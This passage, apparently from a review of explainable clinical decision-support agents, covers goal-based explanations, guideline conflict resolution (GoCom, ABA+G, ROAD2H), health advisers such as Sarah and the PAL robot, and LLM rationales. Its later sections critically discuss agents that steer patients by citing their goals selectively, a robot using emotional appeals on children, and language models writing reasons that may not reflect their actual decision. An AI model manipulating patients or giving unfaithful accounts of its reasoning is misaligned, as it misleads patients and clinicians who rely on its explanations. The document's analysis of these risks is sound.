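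Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that someone wanted an explanation (odds ratio 3.30, 95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the 120 answers came from only 33 people. Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
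| The key facts and an unnecessary further step | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

Stating the overall goal did barely better than repeating the action, presumably because the user had set the goal. A GP who had just asked the agent for help with a flare would likewise learn little from "I wanted to treat the flare."

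Wang and colleagues built an algorithm that has a robot explain actions that would surprise the user. For each action, the robot keeps a set of actions that the user would expect next. If it is about to do something outside that set, it explains the action and adds it to the set so that it won't explain it again. Each user can have separate sets.

A clinical version would have to take the patient into account. Otherwise, once the agent had explained to a GP why it followed a confirmed flare with colchicine, it would treat that pair of actions as expected. It would then give no explanation when it recommended colchicine for someone with healthy kidneys, even though the GP might reasonably have expected naproxen. Explaining only surprising actions would also miss errors that the GP shares. If the agent recommended naproxen because of an old eGFR, a GP who had forgotten about the patient's kidney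 disease wouldn't be surprised and wouldn't get an explanation.

### From kitchens to clinics

None of these studies set out to recruit clinicians. The navy instructors come closest, because they were experts judging a task they knew well, but there were only eight of them and they were thinking about what would help trainees. The general advice to keep explanations short, address the alternative the listener had in mind, and give the reason for a preference probably applies to clinicians too, because it reflects how people talk to each other, but the numerical results probably don't. Nobody knows, for example, whether GPs would value a stated preference as highly as people choosing a way home do, or whether they would mainly want the laboratory result.

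The studies also mostly measured what people liked, trusted or thought they understood. They didn't test whether participants could predict what the agent would do for the next patient, or spot when it was wrong. Liking an explanation also doesn't reliably predict how people behave. *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) reports that children with diabetes followed an agent's suggestions more often when it didn't explain them.

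Leaving out a reason is also riskier in a clinic. For example, a very strict filter would drop the belief that the patient isn't already taking colchicine, because it has nothing to do with naproxen. Yet that belief may be the factor the GP most needs to check, since a second course on top of the first could be poisonous. Designers could mark a few such beliefs for the agent to state whatever the question. XPLAIN used marks for the opposite purpose, to show what the program should leave out.

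The wording of each factor matters too. The algorithm reports only the condition the agent checked, such as "the eGFR was at least 30", so a GP couldn't tell that the result was out of date. Adding the eGFR value and the sample date would make the answer only a few words longer.

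## Explaining choices between conflicting clinical goals

The gout patient comes under at least three guidelines. A gout guideline offers an NSAID, colchicine or a steroid for the flare. A kidney guideline advises against the NSAID, and a diabetes guideline aims to keep blood glucose down, which a steroid would raise. Each guideline makes sense for someone with only that disease, but they conflict for this patient, so whoever picks the drug has to decide which aim to compromise. If the GP asks why that drug was chosen, the most useful answer explains that trade-off.

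Multimorbidity is the combination of two or more long-term conditions. Software can handle it with rules that experts write for each combination of diseases. Erturkmen (2018) describes such a platform in *Management of personalised guideline-driven care plans* and acknowledges that clinicians have to reassess the rules for all the combinations whenever the platform adds a disease. *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?* points out that there are thousands of combinations. Comparing goals instead of diseases should scale better, because one check for opposing effects would work for any two guidelines that mention blood glucose.

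### From guidelines to option sets

GoCom (Goal Comorbidities) is a decision-support system that compares goals. Its guidelines are written in PROforma, a language from Cancer Research UK that represents care as a network of decisions, plans, actions and enquiries. In *Modelling Clinical Goals*, Fox, Alabassi and colleagues argue that explanations made from rules often fail because they don't connect advice to its purpose, so PROforma gives every task a slot for its goal. In one version of the software, a goal is a verb and an object, such as "manage: hypertension". The program skips a task if the patient has already reached its goal and ends a task once its goal comes true, so the goal affects what the program does, unlike an intention in Asbru. But Fox and colleagues collected over 200 goals from routine breast cancer care and found the verb-and-object format too limited for the range they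 expected to need.

In *Towards a goal-oriented methodology* (2020), Kogan, Peleg and colleagues coded the goals and physiological effects of the tasks using standard medical vocabularies, so "lower blood glucose" can have the same code in every guideline.

The group had demonstrated an earlier version on a case with two guidelines. The catalogue entry for that paper, *Goal-driven management of interacting clinical guidelines for multimorbidity patients* (2018), lists aspirin, the prevention of further cardiovascular disease, and duodenal ulcer among its subjects. Here is how GoCom would handle such a patient, with the clinical details filled in for illustration:

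1. A patient takes aspirin to prevent a second heart attack, and a doctor records a new duodenal ulcer. GoCom runs the ulcer guideline on the patient's data and gets two recommendations, to stop NSAIDs and to start a drug that reduces stomach acid.
2. It turns the recommendations into a goal tree, with "treat ulcer" near the top and the specific treatment goals as leaves. The patient already has a tree for heart disease, and Kogan, Peleg and colleagues (2022), in *A Goal-Oriented Methodology for Treatment of Patients with Multimorbidity*, call the collection of trees a patient forest.
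3. An algorithm called the Controller looks for two types of conflict between the trees. One is between starting and stopping the same drug or class of drugs. The other is between opposite physiological effects, such as raising and lowering blood pressure. Here, the drug vocabulary classes aspirin as an NSAID, so the ulcer guideline would stop a drug that the heart guideline calls for.
4. The Controller goes back to the guidelines for alternatives, such as a different drug to prevent clots. According to Kogan, Peleg and colleagues, in *GoCom*, it tries to satisfy as many goals in the forest as possible and to minimise negative effects.
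5. It shows the doctor the combinations that contain no conflict, as "option sets", and explains each one using the guidelines' recommendations and the pattern of reasoning that resolved the conflict. For this patient, an explanation might be, "Replace aspirin, because it is an NSAID and the ulcer guideline stops NSAIDs. The new drug still serves the goal of preventing a heart attack."

The gout patient has both types of conflict, one over naproxen and one over prednisolone's effect on glucose. But GoCom would have no basis for reducing the colchicine dose, because slow clearance by the kidneys is neither type of conflict. It would also miss the danger of adding clarithromycin. Its developers designed it so that they could add more checks.

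Someone also has to add all the codes, and clinicians' time is expensive, so the group tested whether people with technical training could do it. *A Method for Goal-Oriented Guideline Modeling in PROforma and Its Preliminary Evaluation* (2019) reports encouraging results from nine information systems students, though the students made technical and conceptual errors.

### Did GoCom help?

Three clinicians checked GoCom's output on three cases. The developers then ran two studies in which participants wrote management plans for complex, realistic patients with and without the system:

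| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 sixth-year medical students | 27 sixth-year medical students and interns |
| Cases | 2 | 6 |
| Completeness without GoCom | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Completeness with GoCom | 0.71 (p = 0.0005) | 0.78 (p < 0.0001) |
| Correctness without GoCom | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Correctness with GoCom | 0.98 (not significant) | 0.83 (p = 0.001) |

The large gains in completeness suggest that the participants' main problem was leaving things out, which is easy to do when several guidelines apply. Experienced doctors might leave out less and so gain less.

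The contribution of the explanations is less clear. The vast majority of participants found them useful, but the studies compared using GoCom with not using it, so the scores might have risen just as much if the system had listed the option sets without reasons. A third group that saw only the option sets would have shown whether the reasons helped.

### Recommendations as arguments

*Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) treats the same problem as a dispute between recommendations. Its method, ABA+G (assumption-based argumentation with preferences and goals), starts by assuming that every recommendation applies. If one recommends an action and another recommends avoiding it, each attacks the other, though the recommendation to avoid it counts only if the patient has the condition it concerns. The method then finds the largest sets of recommendations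 that don't conflict with each other and can counter every attack from outside the set.

Suppose the program has three recommendations for the gout patient:

- **Colchicine:** give colchicine, which serves the goal of ending the flare.
- **Prednisolone:** give prednisolone, which serves the same goal.
- **No steroids:** avoid steroids, which serves the goal of not raising blood glucose.

Giving prednisolone and avoiding steroids attack each other because the patient has diabetes. Nothing attacks giving colchicine, so it belongs to both of the largest sets, one with prednisolone and the other without steroids.

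To choose between two sets, the program finds the most important goal that only one of them achieves and picks that set. Here both sets end the flare, but only the second avoids raising glucose, so the program picks the second however the GP ranks the two goals. It can add to its explanation that the choice involves no trade-off.

Two days later the patient is vomiting, and colchicine is no longer an option. That leaves two sets with one recommendation each:

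| Set | Ends the flare | Avoids raising glucose | Wins if the more important goal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prednisolone | Yes | No | Ending the flare |
| No steroids | No | Yes | Avoiding a rise in glucose |

When clinical goals conflict, their ranking determines the recommendation, so the explanation has to include it. For example, an agent might say, "I recommend prednisolone because you ranked ending the flare above avoiding a rise in glucose."

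The patient's preferences between treatments apply before the GP's ranking of goals. Suppose the patient once slept badly on steroids and would rather avoid them. In ABA+G, a recommendation can't defeat one that the patient prefers, so the attack from prednisolone on "no steroids" fails. "No steroids" is the only set left, so the program never uses the GP's ranking, even if the GP put ending the flare first. Patients can refuse treatment, so this may well be the right result. But a mild dislike has the same effect as a firm refusal, and the GP would need to know that a preference had decided the result.

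An explanation can give the wrong reason for a recommendation that is correct under the rules, as Čyras and Oliveira's example shows. Their patient has high blood pressure and a high body temperature, and comes under guidelines for breast cancer and hypertension. Two sets remain, one for light exercise and one for no exercise, and both rule out intense exercise. The clinician's goals, in order, are to reduce pain, avoid raising blood pressure, reduce fatigue and avoid raising body temperature. The paper concludes that light exercise is preferable because both sets reduce pain but only light exercise avoids raising blood pressure. Under the paper's rules, though, both sets avoid raising blood pressure and only light exercise reduces pain, so light exercise is still recommended, but for a different reason.

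The recommendation itself is also questionable. Under the guideline, someone with a high temperature "must not" exercise, whereas the patient only "should" do light exercise. The method keeps the direction of recommendations but drops their strength when it turns them into arguments. The "should" therefore overrides the "must not", because body temperature is at the bottom of the clinician's list.

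### ROAD2H and EQRbot

In *ROAD2H*, Domínguez, Prociuk and colleagues (2023) built ABA+G into a commercial records system at a hospital in Serbia. ROAD2H covered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in patients who might also have heart or kidney disease. In one case, a 65-year-old man has COPD and cardiovascular disease. The COPD guideline offers a short-acting beta-agonist, an inhaled drug that opens the airways, but beta-agonists can disturb the heart's rhythm. ROAD2H produces several care plans, including one that uses a different type of inhaler and explains the conflict.

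Five lung specialists each worked through 20 simulated patients, which produced 99 usable records. They accepted at least one of the proposed plans unchanged in 71.7% of cases, and in another 27.3% after removing recommendations that had been mistranslated into Serbian. In interviews, all five said the system offered a wide range of treatment options, and none named a feature they found unhelpful. One thought it would suit doctors with little experience. Another wanted the warnings to distinguish between short-acting and long-acting beta-agonists, and most wanted the system to use more patient data, such as other diseases and test results.

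This is good evidence that the plans were medically acceptable, but it provides little evidence about how well the system explains trade-offs. The records company simplified the screen by treating all the treatments a doctor ticked as equally preferred, so the evaluation left out preferences and goals. The doctors also saw the information in a structured form that was easier to translate, not in the sentences that ABA+G can generate, such as "administration of SAMA has positive contribution on airflow limitation severity" (SAMA is the other type of inhaler). Domínguez and colleagues report favourable comments on the principle of explainable argumentation, but the remarks they quote are mostly about drug options and data entry.

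The doctors chose the plan at the top of the screen in 72% of cases, although the plans were in no particular order. They may have been taking the first one they saw. But in the case of the 65-year-old, the top plan contained the drug the doctor had already selected, so doctors may also have been sticking to their own choices. Either way, a warning attached to a plan further down could easily go unread.

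EQRbot, a chatbot that sends explanations to patients over Telegram, uses argumentation differently. It is part of CONSULT, a project to help people with long-term conditions manage their own care. An earlier template from the project, which fits the gout case, states the facts about the patient, the goal and the claim that the treatment promotes the goal, then concludes that the patient should consider the treatment. *EQRbot* (Castagna, Garton and colleagues, 2023) adds the expert source behind the advice and the value the advice serves, such as safety.

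Each part of the template comes with questions whose answers could defeat the argument, such as whether the source is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether following the advice would promote something bad. A patient can ask follow-up questions to get more of the reasoning, which seems to suit explaining a trade-off better than one long message. The template also needs its own ranking of experts by reliability. Castagna and colleagues, for example, place World Health Organization guidelines above those of a local hospital.

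### Whose goals?

GoCom's goals come from the guidelines or from whoever annotates them. ABA+G takes preferences between treatments from the patient and the ranking of goals from the clinician, and Čyras and Oliveira say that both should come from a discussion between patient and clinician. They base this on *The Ariadne principles*, a set of recommendations for GPs whose patients have several diseases. It warns that such patients have no "single best" choice of treatments and that a shared decision can still turn out badly.

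ABA+G's answer can depend on who ranks the goals. GPs usually prioritise the most threatening condition, while patients usually want relief from their worst symptoms, according to *Integrating general practitioners’ and patients’ perspectives in the development of a digital tool for primary care*. If colchicine is no longer an option, the gout patient might rank relief of the toe pain first and the GP might rank glucose control first, and ABA+G would then give them opposite answers.

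Boeckxstaens, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *A qualitative interpretation of challenges*, found it surprisingly difficult to get patients to state their goals. They interviewed 19 people in Belgium who had COPD and at least one other long-term condition. They asked the first seven to talk about living with their illnesses and the next six about their expectations and daily functioning. For the last six, they used a validated goal-setting tool from occupational therapy. None of these approaches produced a clear list of goals. Many answers were as general as "being healthy" or staying the same. A few people were specific, such as one who wanted to walk by the sea and look at the shops, but only one, who wanted to mow his own lawn, named something he couldn't already do.

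Boeckxstaens and colleagues suggest four explanations. Patients may not think in terms of goals, they may have accepted their situation, pain or fear may keep them from thinking about anything else, or they may feel selfish for wanting more when others already look after them. The interviewers were also fairly inexperienced and deliberately avoided discussing medical decisions, which probably made the task harder. Other researchers have had fairly good response rates with written questions. A patient who can't list five goals for the next five years may still be able to say whether getting rid of the pain is worth a week of high glucose. An agent could therefore wait until a conflict comes up and ask only about the goals involved.

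Another approach starts from a few broad goals and has experts work out what each one implies for care. *Patient-Centered Prioritization of Health Care Processes for Multimorbidity* (Schuttner, Theis and colleagues, 2025) did this with 20 experts and 53 routine tasks in US primary care, such as screening tests and diabetes checks. Screening for tobacco use came first whether the patient's goal was to live longer, function better or have fewer symptoms, but the order of other tasks changed with the goal. The rankings were sensitive to the experts' weights and scores. When the researchers varied these at random, tobacco screening stayed first for living longer in only 27% of runs. Patients advised on the choice of goals and criteria but didn't score the tasks.

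It is also unclear how much patients gain when care follows their goals. The *Italian guidelines on management of persons with multimorbidity and polypharmacy* found no substantial differences between goal-oriented care and the control groups, and made no recommendation. A plan built on a patient's stated goals is therefore not automatically better, though this finding is not a reason to avoid explaining trade-offs.

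### Value judgements in software

One objection is that ranking goals is a value judgement, which software should not hide. No trial can show that a painful toe matters more than a week of high glucose, but once someone has entered the ranking, the output looks like a medical finding, and a busy GP may treat it as one. The problem is worse if a developer or hospital sets a default order that nobody reviews for the individual patient.

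Defenders of explicit goals can reply that somebody has to rank conflicting goals anyway. A doctor who prescribes prednisolone has prioritised treating the flare, usually without saying so, and a model trained on thousands of doctors' past prescriptions would learn the same ranking. If the ranking is written down, the patient can object to it, a colleague can question it, and an auditor can check whether a hospital's default consistently ranks one kind of goal last.

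The reply holds for the ranking itself, but the rule for combining goals is also a value judgement, and it is much harder to see. Suppose one plan achieves only the patient's most important goal and another achieves only the next three. ABA+G always picks the first, because no number of lesser goals can outweigh a greater one. A system that tries to satisfy as many goals as possible, as GoCom does, would lean towards the second. It could also favour whichever disease's guideline lists the most goals. Neither rule is obviously right, and a GP who saw only the ranked list wouldn't know which one the software used.

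The reply also depends on people being able to see and change the ranking, which the doctors using ROAD2H could not do. A better screen would show the second-ranked option and what would make it rank first. For the gout patient, it could add one sentence: "If avoiding a rise in glucose matters more to you than ending the flare quickly, the answer changes to no steroids." The patient can respond to that without having listed their goals.

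## Explaining advice through the patient's own goals

Once the GP has approved the colchicine, the patient has to take the tablets, stop if they have vomiting or diarrhoea, and go for a blood test in about a month. The agent's goals and beliefs explain why it gave this advice, but the patient may want to know why they should follow it. The relevant reasons for that are the patient's own, since the patient is the one who has to act.

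In *Exploring the influence of a user-specific explainable virtual advisor on health behaviour*, Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin (2022) argue for explaining advice through the patient's own goals, and they built an adviser based on this idea. They note that only about 8% of the literature on explainable agents had dealt with personalisation.

### How the adviser works

The adviser is an animated character called Sarah that gives university students tips for coping with study stress. Abdulrahman and colleagues built Sarah by adding three components to an existing design for BDI-style agents.

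The first is a user model, which holds the student's beliefs and goals separately from the agent's own. Some earlier agents guessed what others were thinking by using their own reasoning to simulate it, which works only if both reason the same way. Sarah instead asks multiple-choice questions, stores the answers and applies rules to them.

The second is a library of plans. A main plan names the user, the overall goal (reducing study stress) and a list of subgoals, each of which is to recommend one behaviour. Each subgoal has several sub-plans, and a sub-plan has four parts:

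⟨user, subgoal, preconditions, actions⟩

Each plan's preconditions refer to the user model, and its actions form a branching conversation. Like other BDI agents, the agent picks a plan whose preconditions hold. In a weight-loss example, the subgoal is to recommend exercise, and the sub-plans are to suggest a gym, a daily walk or a sports team. The agent suggests the team to someone who believes that company makes exercise easier.

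The third is a library of explanations that the researchers wrote in advance. Each one mentions something the user thinks or wants, repeats the recommendation, and adds a fact about how to follow it or why it would help. A program could join these parts automatically, but Abdulrahman and colleagues wanted to avoid clumsy sentences, and they could prepare for every case because the lists of answers were fixed.

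For the gout patient, an explanation based on a goal might be: "You want to walk at your granddaughter's wedding, so I suggest taking the colchicine as prescribed. It reduces the inflammation that makes your toe so painful." One based on a belief might be: "You think the tablets will upset your stomach. I still suggest taking them, but the dose is reduced, and you should stop and phone us if you vomit or get diarrhoea."

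The second version treats the patient's belief as an objection to answer, and Sarah often did the same. Sarah recommended the same three behaviours to everyone, and the student's answers affected only the conversation about each behaviour. In one published example, a student says that group study wastes time, and Sarah recommends a study group anyway.

### The study of 91 students

The three behaviours were joining a study group, doing regular physical activity and meeting new people. Abdulrahman and colleagues chose them because an earlier study had found them harder to change than others. The researchers randomly assigned 91 first-year students to hear explanations that cited their beliefs, their goals or both. Every student had to ask Sarah "why?" after each recommendation, so nobody could skip the explanation.

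Students rated how often they intended to do each behaviour, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), before and immediately after the conversation. They also rated their stress from 0 to 10. These are the averages:

| | Beliefs (33 students) | Goals (34 students) | Both (24 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a study group | 2.18 → 2.70 | 2.24 → 2.62 | 2.29 → 2.46 |
| Do physical activity | 3.03 → 3.48 | 3.03 → 3.38 | 3.25 → 3.71 |
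| Meet new people | 2.55 → 2.97 | 2.56 → 3.00 | 2.54 → 3.13 |
| Stress | 6.52 → 5.21 | 5.74 → 4.21 | 5.58 → 4.50 |

Every change was statistically significant except the one for study groups among students who heard both kinds of reason. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other on any behaviour or on stress.

Among students under 21, intention to join a study group rose less in those who heard both kinds of reason than in the others. Abdulrahman and colleagues suggest that the longer conversation, with roughly a third more words, was too demanding. That is plausible, but 63% of the students who heard both kinds of reason were 21 or over, so the finding depends on about nine people. It was also the only difference the researchers found when they split the students by age and tested all three behaviours.

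The study also measured the working alliance, a psychotherapy term for how well a therapist and patient collaborate. It covers agreement on the goals of treatment, agreement on the tasks, and the personal bond, and it is a good predictor of whether patients follow advice. According to the abstract, the explanations could build a "good user-agent relationship", which seems generous given that the group averages for all three parts of the alliance were between 2.45 and 2.93 on a five-point scale, below the midpoint. Trust averaged about 3, though students rated Sarah's integrity at about 4. Many students thought the questions about a bond made no sense for software, and they marked these "not applicable" 17% to 24% of the time.

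Each extra point of trust in Sarah was associated with about 2.5 times the odds that a student's intention to exercise would strengthen, and with a similar increase for meeting people. But students rated their trust after hearing the advice, so finding it appealing may have made them trust Sarah more.

Three weeks later, 46 students answered a follow-up survey. Seven of the nine average intentions were still higher than before the conversation, but only one increase was clearly significant, the one for physical activity among students whose explanations had cited beliefs. The study ran from February to June 2020, when changing COVID-19 rules mostly kept the students from carrying out the recommended behaviours. It therefore can't show whether the advice would change behaviour in ordinary times.

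### Did the explanations cause the change?

All 91 students received explanations, so the study can't show that explanations caused the increases. The advice alone, or ten minutes of questions about their studies, might have had the same effect. Students who have just been told to exercise may also give a higher answer when asked the same question about exercise again. Students with low initial intentions were the most likely to raise them, but some of this would happen by chance, because unusually low ratings tend to be followed by more typical ones.

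*Modelling Working Alliance Using User-aware Explainable Embodied Conversational Agent for Behaviour Change* (Abdulrahman and Richards, 2019) comes closest to including a control group. This earlier experiment with 68 undergraduates compared an adviser that cited students' beliefs with one that gave no explanations. The effect of explaining on intentions, trust and the working alliance depended on the student's gender, stress level and academic ambitions.

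In 2022, Abdulrahman and colleagues described the explaining adviser in this experiment as more successful with students of various profiles. For example, moderately to highly stressed students had stronger intentions after talking to it than unstressed students did. Both groups received explanations, however, so this comparison supports the claim less than it first appears to. They also reported that some students preferred not to have an explanation, and that giving one could damage the relationship. The earlier experiment therefore suggests that explanations help some people, but it doesn't show that they caused the increases in the table.

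Neither experiment compared the user's reasons with the agent's, so the central idea that people respond better to their own goals is untested here. Sarah could have said "I want you to be less stressed" to a third of the students, and Abdulrahman and colleagues recommend a randomised trial of this kind. *In Search of Embodied Conversational and Explainable Agents for Health Behaviour Change* (2021), a review, describes an experiment by Murali and colleagues that gives the idea some indirect support. In that experiment, 40 people who had moved from India to the United States talked to a virtual exercise coach that looked either Indian or American and used arguments suited to one culture or the other. The arguments had a larger effect than the coach's appearance on both satisfaction and people's confidence that they could exercise.

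An explanation's effect may also depend on which of the user's reasons it cites. After studying four behaviours in *Changing users' health behaviour intentions through an embodied conversational agent*, Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin (2022) suggest, as an idea for further study, citing goals when someone doesn't yet want to do something and beliefs when something stands in their way. By that rule, a gout patient who sees no point in the blood test would need to hear what it does for them, while one who thinks the clinic is too far away would need an explanation that addresses the journey.

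The 2021 review describes a two-month trial with a better design for such research. It didn't test explanations, but it had the control group and the measurements of behaviour that Sarah's evaluation lacked. Bickmore and colleagues randomly assigned 122 people to a control group or to a virtual counsellor called Karen, which covered diet, exercise or both. Compared with the control group, people counselled on diet alone ate more fruit and vegetables, and those counselled on exercise alone walked more. People counselled on both didn't improve significantly, possibly because they got only half as much advice on each.

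### Three months with a diabetes robot

PAL (Personal Assistant for a healthy Lifestyle), a European project for children with type 1 diabetes, ran the longest test of explanations in this area. *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management* (Neerincx, van Vught and colleagues, 2019) describes the system. Children met a small robot at the hospital or a diabetes camp, then took home a tablet with an animated version of it. Each child chose goals together with a clinician. Being ready for a sleepover, for example, was divided into learning goals such as knowing when to measure blood glucose, and each learning goal into quizzes and games.

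Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, tested explanations on 48 children aged 6 to 14, who used the system for two and a half to three months. The children alternated between three versions:

- In the cognitive version, based on goals and beliefs, the robot might begin "I want you to learn" and then name a skill, such as recognising high blood sugar.
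- In the emotional version, it might begin "It would make me happy if you learn" and name the same skill.
- In the third version, it gave no explanation.

Kaptein's thesis gives the detailed results. The researchers measured how many quiz questions the children answered before stopping, and how often they asked for another tip, requested an explanation, and followed the robot's suggestions. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how many questions the children answered or how often they asked for another tip. Children rarely pressed the question mark to see an explanation, and only three did so in both versions with explanations, too few to compare the two.

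Surprisingly, children followed the robot's recommendations less often when it explained them. When a child logged in, the screen showed four activities and the robot recommended the top one. Children followed the recommendation 23% of the time without an explanation, 7% with a cognitive explanation and 11% with an emotional one.

This analysis included only 15 children. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.037), but neither explanation type's difference from no explanation remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Kaptein then combined the two types, which averaged 9%, and found that they differed significantly from no explanation (p = 0.011). That comparison wasn't among his original hypotheses, so the result is a reason to be cautious about explanations but doesn't prove that they backfire.

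Kaptein offers three possible reasons. The children may not have read the longer messages and so picked activities more or less at random. They may have read them and decided they already knew what the activity would teach. Or they may have felt they were being told what to do and resisted.

The first reason doesn't fit the numbers very well. A child who picked one of the four activities at random would pick the recommended one 25% of the time, which is close to the rate without explanations. For the rate to fall to 7% or 11%, children would have had to avoid the recommended activity or close the list without choosing anything. The other two reasons fit better, but they have opposite implications. A child who skips a quiz on low blood sugar because she already knows the answers has used the explanation well, while one who skips it out of irritation has not. Kaptein suggests asking children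 why they chose an activity, which the project's constraints had prevented.

How the system chose its explanations may also have contributed. One activity could serve many learning goals, and the program mentioned one of them at random. It also presented the goal as something the robot wanted. A child who had chosen to work towards a sleepover might have responded better to "You want to sleep over at a friend's, and this quiz covers what to do if you start to shake." The study didn't test explanations like this, so its results aren't direct evidence against Sarah's approach.

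### Informing a choice or steering it

Citing someone's own goals can help them decide, but it can also be an effective way to get them to do what the designer wants. Abdulrahman and colleagues are aware of this problem, and in the study of 91 students they say they use "persuade" to mean motivate or encourage and don't intend to change anyone's beliefs. But their other 2022 paper starts from the premise that changing people's behaviour requires persuading them to change their goals or beliefs.

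Suppose the gout patient really has told the agent about the granddaughter's wedding on Saturday. The wedding is a good reason to treat the flare, but not to choose colchicine over prednisolone, since either might get the patient walking in time. If the patient asks "why not the steroid?", the honest answer is that prednisolone can raise blood glucose. If the agent brings up the wedding instead, it is using a goal that matters to the patient to support a choice that the goal doesn't favour.

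The wedding also gives the patient a reason to worry about colchicine, which can cause diarrhoea. An explanation that leaves this out and mentions the wedding only where it supports the advice steers the patient instead of informing them.

It also matters whether the goal influenced the advice. Sarah would have recommended a study group whatever the student wanted, so "you want better marks, so join a study group" would mislead a student who thought Sarah had considered their situation. A developer could test this by changing the goal in the user model and running the program again. If only the wording changes, the program is using the goal to motivate the user, not to choose the advice.

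It isn't necessarily wrong for an agent to give most patients the same advice but explain it through each patient's own goals. Doctors advise nearly all smokers to quit, and a good doctor will talk about money to one patient and grandchildren to another. The advice is sound for both, and each hears the reason most likely to matter to them. The agent can do this without misleading anyone if it is open about giving the same advice to others, for example by saying, "I suggest this to most students, and in your case it might also help with your marks."

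Trying to change what someone believes or wants needs more care. If a patient thinks colchicine is an antibiotic, the agent is plainly giving information when it corrects them. But a patient who would rather put up with a sore toe than take another tablet isn't making a factual mistake. The agent can describe what a week without treatment is likely to involve, and should then accept the patient's decision.

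The emotional explanations in PAL are harder to defend. Saying the robot would be happy doesn't show that a quiz is useful, and a six-year-old may feel responsible for the robot's feelings. The 2021 review lists this kind of emotional manipulation among the ethical risks of conversational agents, along with dependence on them. In PAL, children didn't follow more suggestions with the emotional wording than with the cognitive wording, so the emotional wording had little benefit to justify the risk.

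If developers measure success only by how often patients follow advice, they will tend to keep explanations that steer patients and drop those that let patients make a well-informed refusal. They would also count it as a failure when a child correctly decides that she doesn't need a quiz. A better evaluation would also test whether patients can name the alternatives and the main drawback of what they chose.

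### Keeping a patient's beliefs and goals

An agent has to collect a patient's reasons before it can cite them, and those reasons can be more revealing than test results. Sarah's students disclosed little more than their opinions of study groups, but a patient might tell an agent that she doubts her diagnosis, has stopped taking her tablets, or cares more about drinking with friends than about living to 90. She may be happy for the agent to use this in a conversation but not for her daughter, her employer or even her GP to read it.

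Abdulrahman and colleagues didn't ask students how they felt about disclosing their beliefs and goals, and they recommend that future studies do so. They wonder whether the longer conversation, which covered both beliefs and goals, seemed intrusive, since students in that group were the most likely to mark questions about a bond with Sarah as not applicable. This is weak evidence, as the students may have thought the questions didn't suit a computer program.

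PAL has the most developed approach to privacy among these systems. By default, the system keeps what a child tells the robot from parents and clinicians. The exceptions are signs of serious risk, such as very high or low blood glucose or a long-lasting negative mood. Children and adults can agree to change the default, for instance while a child is staying with a friend. Neerincx and colleagues added these agreements because the people they consulted wanted both privacy for the child and enough information to keep the child safe.

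A similar rule would suit the gout patient. The agent could tell the GP about vomiting whatever the patient's settings, because vomiting may be a sign of poisoning, but share the remark about the granddaughter's wedding only if the patient agrees. The patient should know about this exception before the conversation starts. A patient who finds out afterwards that the agent passed on a remark may stop telling it about symptoms as well.

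PAL also estimated children's emotions from what they typed. An inferred belief or feeling needs at least as much protection as a stated one, and it is more likely to be wrong. Stated beliefs can also be inaccurate, because a patient choosing from a list may pick an option that is only roughly right. If the agent later says "you think the tablets don't work" to someone who meant that they work slowly, the explanation will be irrelevant and possibly insulting. Patients therefore need to be able to see and correct what the agent has stored about them.

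A patient's goals also go out of date. The design that Sarah is based on includes a memory of past conversations, which could let an agent bring up an old goal to encourage a new behaviour. The researchers switched it off because they were studying only a single session. In long-term care, such a memory would save patients from repeating themselves, but it could also lead the agent to urge the gout patient to get fit for a wedding that has already happened. The agent could ask whether a goal still matters before citing it, and delete it if it doesn't.

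## Agents whose goals are narrated or inferred

The agents in the earlier sections mostly had goals, plans or recommendations stored in a form a program could look up. Most clinical agents built since 2024 instead run on large language models, which generate text a word or part of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a large amount of text. If the GP asks why such an agent recommended colchicine, it can generate an answer as fluent as a colleague's, such as "I want to end the flare without harming the kidneys". But this answer is newly generated text and may not match what led the model to choose the drug.

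How much the GP can rely on such an explanation depends on where it comes from. The explanation can be free text that the model writes about its own answer, a log of the plans and tools the agent used, or an explicit plan that the model only puts into words.

### Rationales, logs and explicit plans

A rationale is free text in which a model gives its reasons. It is called a chain of thought if the model writes it step by step before answering. *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Collaco, Prabha and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Mayo Clinic, describes a mental health example called DSM5AgentFlow. An agent playing a therapist talks to one playing the client, and then a third agent reasons step by step to a diagnosis.

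A rationale shows only that the model wrote those words. They may well have influenced the answer, because a model's output depends partly on the text it has already written. But the model may also have been set to recommend colchicine from the start and have written reasons to fit. The GP can't tell which by reading the rationale, because a medically sound reason looks the same either way.

When an agent uses tools, the software around the model can log each call, such as a search of the patient's record, along with its result. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical question-answering agent that can search for evidence before it answers. The software labels each document with the search that found it, so a reader can trace a citation in the reasoning back to the text the model received.

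This kind of log reliably records which calls the agent made, in what order, and what they returned, so it can expose some false explanations. If the gout agent writes that it searched the medication list for clarithromycin and the log contains no such search, the explanation is wrong. The log can't confirm a true explanation, though, because the agent may have retrieved the list and ignored it.

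The log may also contain a plan that the model wrote at the start. If the software carries out the steps as written, the plan explains the later actions much as a BDI agent's intention does. If the model chooses each step afresh, it may have disregarded the plan. Either way, the log doesn't explain why the model planned a course of colchicine rather than prednisolone.

The strongest guarantee comes from using explicit plans to make the decision and a language model only to word the explanation. For instance, a BDI agent could choose colchicine, and a program could pass the seven factors behind that choice to a model, which would write them up for the GP. The explanation is then as reliable as the agent's own records, provided the model doesn't add or change anything. But the model might write "Colchicine is the safest choice for this patient's kidneys", a comparison that isn't among the seven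 factors. A developer could guard against this by having another program turn the finished text back into factors and compare them with the originals.

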